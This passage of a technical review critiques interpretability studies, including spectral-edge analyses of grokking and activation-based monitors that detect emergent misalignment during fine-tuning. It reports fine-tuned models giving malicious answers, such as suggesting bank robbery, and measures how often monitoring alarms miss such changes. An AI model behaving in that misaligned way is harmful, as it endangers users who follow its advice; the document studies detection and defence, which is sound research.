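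This is possible because KL divergence gives very little weight to improbable tokens. Suppose two models assign nearly all their probability to the same token, but model A gives some other token a probability of one in a million and model B gives it one in a billion. The KL divergence is about 0.000006 nats, yet the gap between the two tokens' logits differs by 6.9 between the models. Large differences in the hidden vectors can produce logit differences like this.

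Nielsen and colleagues also found dissimilar hidden vectors in two image classifiers with nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18. In one classifier, the cluster for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in the other it lay between those for cars and horses. However, the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1 nats, so their outputs were not close. The example shows that nearly equal test losses don't guarantee similar hidden vectors, which is a weaker claim than the theorem.

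A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a stricter distance, the root mean squared difference between two models' logits after subtracting each model's average logit on each input. It proves that if this distance is small enough, the models' final hidden vectors must be nearly linear transformations of each other. KL divergence also gives a guarantee if no probability falls below some value τ, because the squared logit distance is then at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. But with Pythia's 50,304 logits, τ can't exceed 1/50,304, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.001 nats would allow a squared logit distance of over 23,000, so the bound is no constraint in practice.

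The choice of output distance therefore affects what we can conclude about the network's internals. Two late checkpoints with a small KL divergence between their outputs may still have quite different final hidden vectors. Logits are more informative, but they constrain only the final hidden vectors, not the earlier layers.

Similar internal representations don't guarantee identical functions either. Truong and Phan compared five digit classifiers trained to *neural collapse*, in which the activations for each class gather around one point and the points spread out evenly. The classifiers' final layers were still distinguishable after alignment. The alignment left an error of about 13%, though, so the networks' activations had a similar broad geometry but weren't identical.

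### The spectral edge

These results concern what networks could do. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, by Yongzhong Xu, makes a stronger claim about what they do. It claims that the main directions of learning have structure in the function, but no structure that the usual descriptions of a network's internals can detect. Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 weights on half of all input pairs for six operations modulo 97. Each operation had three random starts, with and without weight decay, for a total of 36 runs. With weight decay, the networks grokked addition, subtraction, multiplication and x² + y², but never x² + xy + y² or x³ + xy.

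At each step, Xu takes the latest 20 updates to the 131,072 attention weights and calculates the dot product of every pair. These dot products form a 20 × 20 *Gram matrix*. For the two updates in the first section, (4, 2) and (2, 4), the Gram matrix has rows (20, 16) and (16, 20). Its eigenvalues, 36 and 4, are the squared singular values we found there, so this small matrix is enough to find the main directions of movement. Unlike trajectory modes, these directions change as the window of 20 updates moves forward.

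The *spectral edge* is the group of leading directions v₁, v₂, … before a marked drop in the eigenvalues. Xu tracked the gap between the second and third eigenvalues. It shrank by a factor of 15 to 110 in all 12 runs that grokked, and by a comparable factor in only one of the 24 that did not.

The gap therefore separates the two groups of runs well, but it's less clear that Xu is right to interpret it as updates concentrating in fewer directions. Eigenvalues grow with the square of the update size, so if every update became 6.3 times smaller, the gap would shrink by a factor of 40, the reported average, even if the directions and their relative importance stayed the same. The ratio of the two eigenvalues would not have this problem.

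The underlying theory has a similar difficulty. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, assumes that the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values is much greater than 1, but reports a ratio of about 1.12 for a version of GPT-2. The position of the edge also depends on the optimiser. In a model with 51 million weights, the edge came after the first direction with Muon and after the second with AdamW. All the directions in a window were far above the level expected from noise, so the edge separates stronger movement from weaker movement, and the directions below it may matter too.

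### Three searches inside the network

Xu tested three ways in which the leading directions might correspond to something inside the network.

The first was that each direction belongs to one attention head. Xu divides a direction's entries into 32 blocks, one for each combination of two layers, four heads and four types of attention matrix, and finds the block with the largest share of the squared length. This share, the *head purity*, was about 0.14. Xu compares it with 0.125, each head's share if all eight contributed equally, and concludes that the direction covers all the heads.

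But the maximum is over 32 blocks, so equal shares would be 1/32, or about 0.03. Each block has 4,096 weights, so even the largest share of a random direction would be close to that. The measured value is more than four times as high. A direction might lie almost entirely in one type of matrix, such as the value matrices, and cover the eight heads equally. No single head would dominate, as Xu says, but the direction would still have a clear location in the network. Alternatively, the paper may have added up the four matrix types before taking the maximum, in which case the baseline would be right despite the error in the stated definition.

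The second possibility was that moving the weights along a leading direction changes the activations in only a few directions. Xu moved the weights slightly, recorded the change in the residual stream for each input, and found that the effective number of directions in these changes was about 40 out of 128. This rules out a single activation feature, but we can't tell whether 40 is high or low without the corresponding number for random weight directions.

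The third test used a sparse autoencoder with 512 features. For each leading direction, Xu listed the 20 features whose activity changed most, then compared the lists for pairs of directions. The Jaccard similarity between lists ranged from 0.25 for addition to 0.60 for subtraction. Pairs of random weight directions had average similarities of 0.30 to 0.83, depending on the operation. For every operation, the similarity between leading directions was no higher than the random average, so the overlap is not specific to the edge.

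However, this test only measures whether two directions affect the same features. It can't show whether one direction acts through a recognisable group of features, or whether any feature fires periodically. Xu also compared the overlap with that of artificial pairs of directions separated by the same angle, and got p-values of at least 0.97. If the test was for unusually high overlap, as seems likely, the real overlap was unusually low, which would be a difference that the autoencoder did detect.

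### Patterns over the inputs

Xu next asked which inputs respond most when the weights move along a leading direction. For input x and direction vₖ, the response is

fₖ(x) = |h(x; θ + εvₖ) − h(x; θ)|²

where h is the residual stream at the first position after the last layer, θ is the list of weights, and ε is 0.5% of the length of the attention weights. This pattern over inputs is the *functional mode* of vₖ.

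For addition, Xu averages fₖ over all pairs of numbers with the same sum modulo 97. A Fourier transform then splits the variation in these 97 averages across 48 frequencies. The *Fourier concentration* is the largest share of this variation at any one frequency. The table gives the results for a network that had grokked addition.

| Direction | Position | Strongest frequency | Fourier concentration |
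|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | Edge | 26 | 0.33 |
| v₂ | Edge | 26 | 0.16 |
| v₃ | Edge | 25 | 0.40 |
| v₄ | Below the edge | 8 | 0.18 |
| v₅ | Below the edge | 26 | 0.12 |

Xu compares the concentration, 0.40, with 1/48, or 0.021, and describes it as a 19-fold increase. But the concentration is the largest of 48 frequencies' shares, while 0.021 is their average. For white noise, the largest share averages (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/48)/48, or about 0.093 (this reference's calculation, not Xu's), so the increase is about fourfold. The concentration is still far too high to be chance, so the periodic pattern is real.

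It is less clear whether the pattern is special to the edge. The concentration for v₂ is lower than for v₄, and v₅ has the same strongest frequency as v₁. Xu also treats frequencies 25 and 26 as a single mode because they are neighbours, but waves with these frequencies are completely uncorrelated over a full cycle of 97 numbers, just like waves with frequencies 25 and 3.

For multiplication, grouping the inputs by their product showed little structure. The concentration for v₁ was 0.054, lower than the average for white noise. Xu then used *discrete logarithms*, which turn multiplication into addition. With modulus 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, we can multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5 modulo 7. When Xu grouped the inputs by the sum of their discrete logarithms, the concentration for v₁ rose to 0.32, and all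 three leading directions had the same strongest frequency, 29. As a control, Xu applied the same grouping to the addition network, where it reduced the concentration to between 0.2 and 0.3 times its former value. This is the paper's most convincing result, since a procedure that found waves everywhere would not give such different results for the two groupings.

The results for the other two operations were less clear. For subtraction, the leading directions had three different frequencies, and their average concentration of 0.16 was no higher than that of the directions below the edge. Xu reports this as a negative result. For x² + y², none of five Fourier bases gave a dominant frequency.

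Because x² + y² equals (x + y)² − 2xy, Xu tested whether the network might combine addition and multiplication. Waves suited to the two operations explained at most 4% of the variance in the residual stream's response, and adding products of these waves raised this to 16%. The products increased the variance explained by about 12 percentage points for x² + y², and by 9 to 11 points for addition and multiplication, which don't need such a combination. These similar gains don't support Xu's claim that the products help specifically with x² + y².

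In a network trained on addition, multiplication and x² + y² together, the share of frequency 26 in the x² + y² response rose from 0.09 to 0.20. Xu interprets this as reuse of the addition circuit, whose frequency was also 26 in the network trained on addition alone. But separate networks usually learn different frequencies, as in Nanda and colleagues' experiments. To support this interpretation, we would need to know which frequencies the jointly trained network uses for addition.

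### Is there a category mismatch?

Xu concludes that heads, activation features and sparse autoencoders fail because of a "category mismatch", since they describe representations while the spectral edge is a property of functions. But fₖ measures how far an internal vector moves, and some of this movement may not affect the outputs, so fₖ isn't purely functional either. Honarvar's *Mode Dynamics* avoids this problem by measuring the change in the logits.

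The squared length in fₖ can also hide structure. Suppose that moving along a weight direction changes the residual stream by (cos φ, sin φ), where φ = 2π · 26(a + b)/97. As a + b goes from 0 to 96, this change travels around a circle 26 times. Its length is always 1, so fₖ is the same for every input and doesn't reveal the frequency, which the two internal coordinates would show.

Something like this occurs in Xu's own data. Projecting the residual stream's response to v₁ onto its first principal component gives a Fourier concentration of 0.67, compared with 0.33 for f₁. The clearest wave in the addition experiment therefore appears along a direction in the activations.

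The comparison was also uneven, because the analysis of fₖ used a basis chosen for the task, while the tests of heads and autoencoder features did not. The functional analysis found nothing on multiplication either when it used the wrong basis. Whether the basis suits the task seems to matter most.

Nanda and colleagues had already found suitable internal coordinates for modular addition. Along each of the ten MLP directions that carry their network's key frequencies, a single wave in a + b explained 93% to 98% of the variance. Most neurons were close to a simple combination of sines and cosines at one frequency, and in one attention head, attention to the first number varied periodically with frequency 35. Xu did not look for directions like these in any of the three tests.

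Xu could reply that these are properties of a trained network, while the spectral edge describes how it changes. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* argues that the same frequencies appear in both, and cites Nanda and colleagues as having found frequency 25 for addition modulo 97. Nanda and colleagues' main network used modulus 113, and 25 was not among its key frequencies. They also trained networks on other prime moduli, but even one that used modulus 97 and frequency 25 would have had a different random start from Xu's. The relevant comparison is between the directions in which Xu's network moved during training and the frequencies that the same network used at the end.

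### What does the edge become after grokking?

Another problem is that the main Fourier spectra come from a single random start and were measured after the networks had grokked, when the updates may no longer reflect learning. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026) separated the updates into the part due to the gradient and the part due to weight decay for two other tasks. In Dyck-1, a network reads a string of brackets and predicts how deeply nested each position is. In SCAN, it translates commands such as "jump left twice" into sequences of actions.

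| Task | Gradient's share of movement along v₁ before grokking | At grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 97.6% | 5.3% |
| SCAN | 88.7% | 0.2% |

Weight decay accounts for the rest. It moves the weights towards zero, so its update is parallel to the weight vector. When weight decay dominates the updates, v₁ should therefore point largely along the current weights, and f₁ measures the effect of slightly scaling up all the attention weights. In a network that adds using waves, this scaling could easily produce a periodic response. The pattern would then reflect what the network had learned but be little evidence of how training selected it.

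This may not apply to modular arithmetic. Xu says the gradient keeps contributing to the edge in those networks after grokking, but describes its share only as "high". In Dyck-1, the gradient's share was back at 87% late in training, so the shift towards weight decay lasted only in SCAN. A simple control would be to calculate the Fourier concentration using the weights as the direction.

The same idea might explain what Xu calls a paradox. In networks that had grokked Dyck-1, removing v₁ and v₂ from the attention weights lowered accuracy by 0.58 on average, while removing random pairs of directions had almost no effect. But moving the weights along v₁ barely changed the outputs. Xu explains this by saying that the function depends on the edge's orientation, not on the network's position along it. A simpler explanation is that v₁ points largely along the weights, so removing it deletes a large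 part of them, while removing a random pair deletes almost nothing. A fairer control would remove the same share of the weights' length in each case.

These experiments also test how far functional modes extend beyond arithmetic. In Dyck-1, the response to the leading directions had a Fourier concentration of 0.87 over 13 nesting depths. But the strongest frequency was the lowest one, and a response that rose linearly with depth would score 0.62. Nesting depth isn't cyclic, so the high value is weaker evidence of a wave than a similar value would be for modular addition. The directions below the edge had the same pattern. In SCAN, the edge had almost no functional content after grokking, with an R-squared of 0.04.

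The shrinking gap recurred in both tasks. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that the gap between the second and third eigenvalues fell by an average factor of 33 in Dyck-1 and 43 in SCAN. But in every run that grokked, the largest drop between consecutive eigenvalues was from the first to the second, so the gap between the second and third lies entirely below the edge.

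### What would show a real difference?

In small networks that had learned addition or multiplication, Xu found that the leading directions of weight change didn't belong to single heads, and that the network's response to them varied periodically over the inputs. Lin's kernel eigenvectors, which don't depend on recent updates, also lined up with Fourier waves in networks trained on modular addition, so the periodic structure doesn't depend on Xu's method. But this evidence doesn't establish a category mismatch, because nothing yet suggests that the periodic structure is missing from the activations.

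A better test would use the change in the logits instead of fₖ, and compare the leading directions with random directions and with the weights. It would also look for waves in the activations of the same network at the same checkpoints, using random directions in the activations as a baseline. If the logits showed a pattern that no such search of the activations could find, the two kinds of coordinate would capture different structure. If the pattern appeared in both but at different times, they would still give different timelines for the same learning. Something like this already happens with dictionary features in Pythia, whose firing patterns settle well before their decoder directions do.

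## Which coordinates detect a harmful change during fine-tuning?

Coordinates are hard to rank when each comes from a different experiment. A problem in *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can compute many kinds of coordinate at the same checkpoints and use each one to predict the same outcome.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about topics such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. The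 training loss is a poor guide to this change because it measures only how well a model fits the training answers. Questioning the model at every checkpoint and grading its answers works better but takes much more computation. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model's activations could be used to detect the change with less computation.

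### Seven trait directions

They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Their coordinates come from five steps:

1. For each trait, write five instructions that tell the model to show it and five that tell it to do the opposite.
2. Combine every instruction with the same 30 questions and record the residual stream at the last input token in one layer. This gives 150 activations for the trait and 150 against it.
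3. Subtract the average of the activations against the trait from the average of those for it, and rescale the result to length 1. This is the trait's direction.
4. At each checkpoint, average the activations over 115 neutral prompts and measure how far this average has moved along each direction since the start.
5. Divide by the length of the starting average, because activations are about 80 times as large in some models as in others.

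Suppose a layer has two dimensions, a trait's direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the average activation moves from (10, 5) to (9, 3). The movement is (−1, −2), which is −2.2 units along the trait's direction. Dividing by the length of the starting average, 11.2, gives a coordinate of −0.20.

A *regressor*, a model that predicts a number, then estimates the misalignment rate from the seven coordinates. The main one is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Nghiem and colleagues measured the true rate by having GPT-4o grade each checkpoint's answers to 72 questions. They excluded refusals, code and incoherent answers, and called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the remaining answers were misaligned. If no answers are excluded, four misaligned answers out of 72 are 5.6% and five are 6.9%, so one answer can change the label.

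They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights using *LoRA*, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. They fitted a separate regressor for each model on four datasets and tested it on three others: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and number sequences with sinister associations. The test runs had 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

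### Comparing the alarms

The table gives the share of dangerous checkpoints that each alarm missed and the share of safe checkpoints that triggered it. The AUC measures how well the regressor ranks dangerous checkpoints above safe ones. Ridge is a linear regression that penalises large coefficients. The paper shows the false-alarm rates for the semantic and random directions only in a chart.

| Coordinates | Regressor | Missed | False alarms | AUC |
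|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One persona vector, for "evil" | Ridge | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the weight change in each layer | Ridge | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Seven principal components of activation change | Ridge | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| 256 SAE features | Ridge | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Seven semantic directions, such as formality and humour | Random forest | 36.9% | – | – |
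| Seven random directions | Random forest | 43.9% | – | – |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The semantic and random directions are the most useful controls, because they show that the choice of the seven numbers matters. But Nghiem and colleagues chose the traits with misalignment in mind, and one of their instructions against harmlessness tells the model to ignore safety and ethics. The other coordinates lacked this advantage. When the researchers instead used measured misalignment rates to find seven directions, the alarm still missed 19.8%. Knowing what to look for therefore helped more than a modest amount of labelled data, but that knowledge doesn't help with a harmful change that nobody has thought of.

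The choice of regressor matters almost as much as the choice of coordinates. With Ridge, the trait directions missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and gave 21.1% false alarms, which is worse overall than the principal components. With a random forest, the principal components missed 58.5%. The percentages of missed checkpoints also exaggerate the differences in how much information the coordinates carry. For example, SAE features with a random forest had an AUC of 0.963 but missed 40.1%, so the forest ranked the checkpoints well but predicted rates that were too low.

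A direction that accounts for most of the movement isn't enough to detect harmful changes either. One axis explained 78.6% of the variation in the trait coordinates at the end of the fitting runs, but an alarm based on it alone had an 18.9% miss rate. Two Llama runs moved equally far along this axis, yet one had a misalignment rate of 4.0% and the other 29.2%.

### Persona vectors

The persona vector in the table is a trait direction too. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Their method automatically extracts the direction from a plain-language description of a trait (see the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Nghiem and colleagues built theirs from 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful responses. Their vector detected most of the dangerous checkpoints but also responded to many safe ones.

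As well as monitoring a trait with its persona vector, researchers can subtract the vector from the activations while the model generates text to suppress the trait, or add it during fine-tuning to prevent the model from learning the trait. Suppose the training data would shift the activations two units towards "evil". If researchers add those two units, the weights don't need to change to produce the shift, and it disappears when researchers stop adding the vector.

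### A weak test of dictionary features

The SAE result is weak evidence about dictionary features in general, because this dictionary had only 256 features for activations with 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions and was trained in a few seconds on a small sample. Nghiem and colleagues also averaged the activations over prompts before encoding them, which can hide a feature that fires rarely. For example, if a feature's input is 5 on one prompt and −1 on nine others, applying a ReLU to each prompt separately gives an average activity of 0.5. Averaging first gives an input of −0.4, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the feature looks inactive.

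Wang and colleagues encoded activations with a dictionary of 2.1 million features, then averaged each feature's activity. They used 44 prompts to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, and added each one's decoder direction to the activations to see whether it caused misaligned answers. The most effective feature, which they call the "toxic persona", fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. The change in its activity separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. However, they had selected the feature using some of the same models, so this result is weaker evidence than perfect separation on new models would be. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also relies on knowing what to look for, since its final step is to hand-pick features whose labels suggest things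 like deception or jailbreaks.

The toxic persona feature rose when 5% of the training examples were bad, although measured misalignment was 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues suggest using such features for early warning. But each mixture was used to train a separate model, so the result doesn't show that the feature rises before misalignment appears within a single run. The rise at 5% could also be a false alarm.

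### How far can the alarm be trusted?

Within a run, the trait alarm gave little advance warning. Of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the alarm went off before the measured rate crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. It is useful for deciding when to run the resource-intensive questions, but not for predicting their results even ten steps ahead.

The safe checkpoints were also fairly easy to classify. Of the 251, 156 came from the number sequences, which never made any model dangerous and hardly moved the activations. All five false alarms came from the other 95, a rate of 5.3%, but they were all in runs that later became dangerous.

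A matched control gives stronger evidence. Nghiem and colleagues took prompts about extreme sports with answers that endorsed reckless behaviour, and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They then fine-tuned every model separately on each set of answers. Final misalignment rates were 7.4% to 26.4% after training on the reckless answers and less than 0.5% after training on the safe ones. In Llama, safe fine-tuning moved the trait coordinates 72% as far as reckless fine-tuning did, but the predicted misalignment rate was only 21% as high. The alarm missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and had a false alarm rate of 0.9%, so it responds to more than the amount of change. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed four of eight dangerous checkpoints. The two sets of answers also came from different sources, so they may differ in style as well as in safety.

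The alarm has to be fitted on dangerous examples. When the datasets were regrouped and the regressors were fitted without any harmful advice, the alarm missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. When extreme sports was also excluded, it missed 68.0%, and almost no dangerous checkpoints remained for fitting in three of the four models.

The alarms can also miss dangerous checkpoints when the model or training method changes. A random forest fitted on the four smaller models missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, while Ridge missed 34.5%. The forest's AUC was still 0.83, so the coordinates carried useful information but the predicted rates were too low. Refitting it on the larger model's own runs reduced the misses to 16.4%. The same forest missed none in Phi-4, another model of that size. When training could change all the weights instead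 of only a LoRA correction, the original alarms missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints. They never went off in models that were misaligned before the run, perhaps because the coordinates measure change from its start.

### Does fine-tuning create new features?

Directions and dictionaries from the original model can detect a change only if they still describe the fine-tuned model. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue in *Feature Drift* (2026) that they largely do, because fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire. They trained dictionaries with 65,536 features on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. Moving from ordinary text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving to the chat model added another 2% to 3%.

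To test whether the dictionaries work only because the two models' activations are similar, the researchers looked at tokens where the cosine similarity was below 0.9 (13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer). The dictionary's error on these tokens was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared difference between the models, so the dictionary captured some of what fine-tuning had changed. The Jaccard similarity between the models' active features was only 0.1 to 0.5. This fits their account, but a dictionary from the base model cannot represent a new feature, which would only add to the error.

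Their causal test concerns refusal, which chat models learn in fine-tuning. In Gemma-2-2B, they found the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and rebuilt it from the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model. Removing either the original or the rebuilt direction cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing a version rebuilt from the features that responded most in the base model cut it only to about 70%, and the two sets shared five features. So features that existed before fine-tuning can control refusal afterwards. However, the successful reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the original direction, so it accounts for 26% of that direction's squared length, and the rest could still include something new.

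Ordinary fine-tuning repurposes features too. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that training on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of features, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning disrupted code features even when the task was unrelated to programming. A detector that flagged any large change in a feature would therefore often flag harmless fine-tuning.

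### Predicting misalignment and explaining it

Nghiem and colleagues acknowledge that their alarm doesn't identify the cause of misalignment, and their experiments show why we shouldn't infer a cause from it. A forest using only the honesty direction missed just 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, and one using honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility made the same decisions as one using all seven traits. But a forest using harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness missed every dangerous checkpoint in Llama. The ranking of traits by importance also differed greatly between models. A trait can be a good predictor of misalignment because the two change together, whether or not the trait contributes to misalignment.

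A coordinate can predict misalignment before the harmful training begins. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. These activations may help identify the questions most likely to draw bad answers, but they can't be used to see what the fine-tuning did, because they are measured before it starts.

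Intervening on a direction gives better evidence about what causes a harmful change. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion weights on risky financial advice, which raised its misalignment rate from 0 to 40.7%. Adding an honesty direction from the original model made the fine-tuned model more honest than the original, but the misalignment rate fell only to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. The direction kept its meaning after fine-tuning, since it still controlled honesty, but a loss of honesty can't fully explain the misalignment.

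Wang and colleagues have better causal evidence for the toxic persona feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. However, adding it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the full pattern of any fine-tuned model's behaviour. The experiments also don't show why training on bad advice strengthens the feature.

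Wang and colleagues suggest that a misaligned persona makes bad advice more likely, so strengthening it lowers the training loss. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* proposes that harmful features grow because they overlap with the features that training strengthens. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding two units along one also adds one unit along the other, even if that doesn't help the model fit the data. Both effects could operate at once. To separate them, researchers could look for a harmful feature that would lower the loss if strengthened but doesn't overlap with the features for the task. If Wang and colleagues are right, fine-tuning should strengthen it, while overlap alone gives no reason to expect this.
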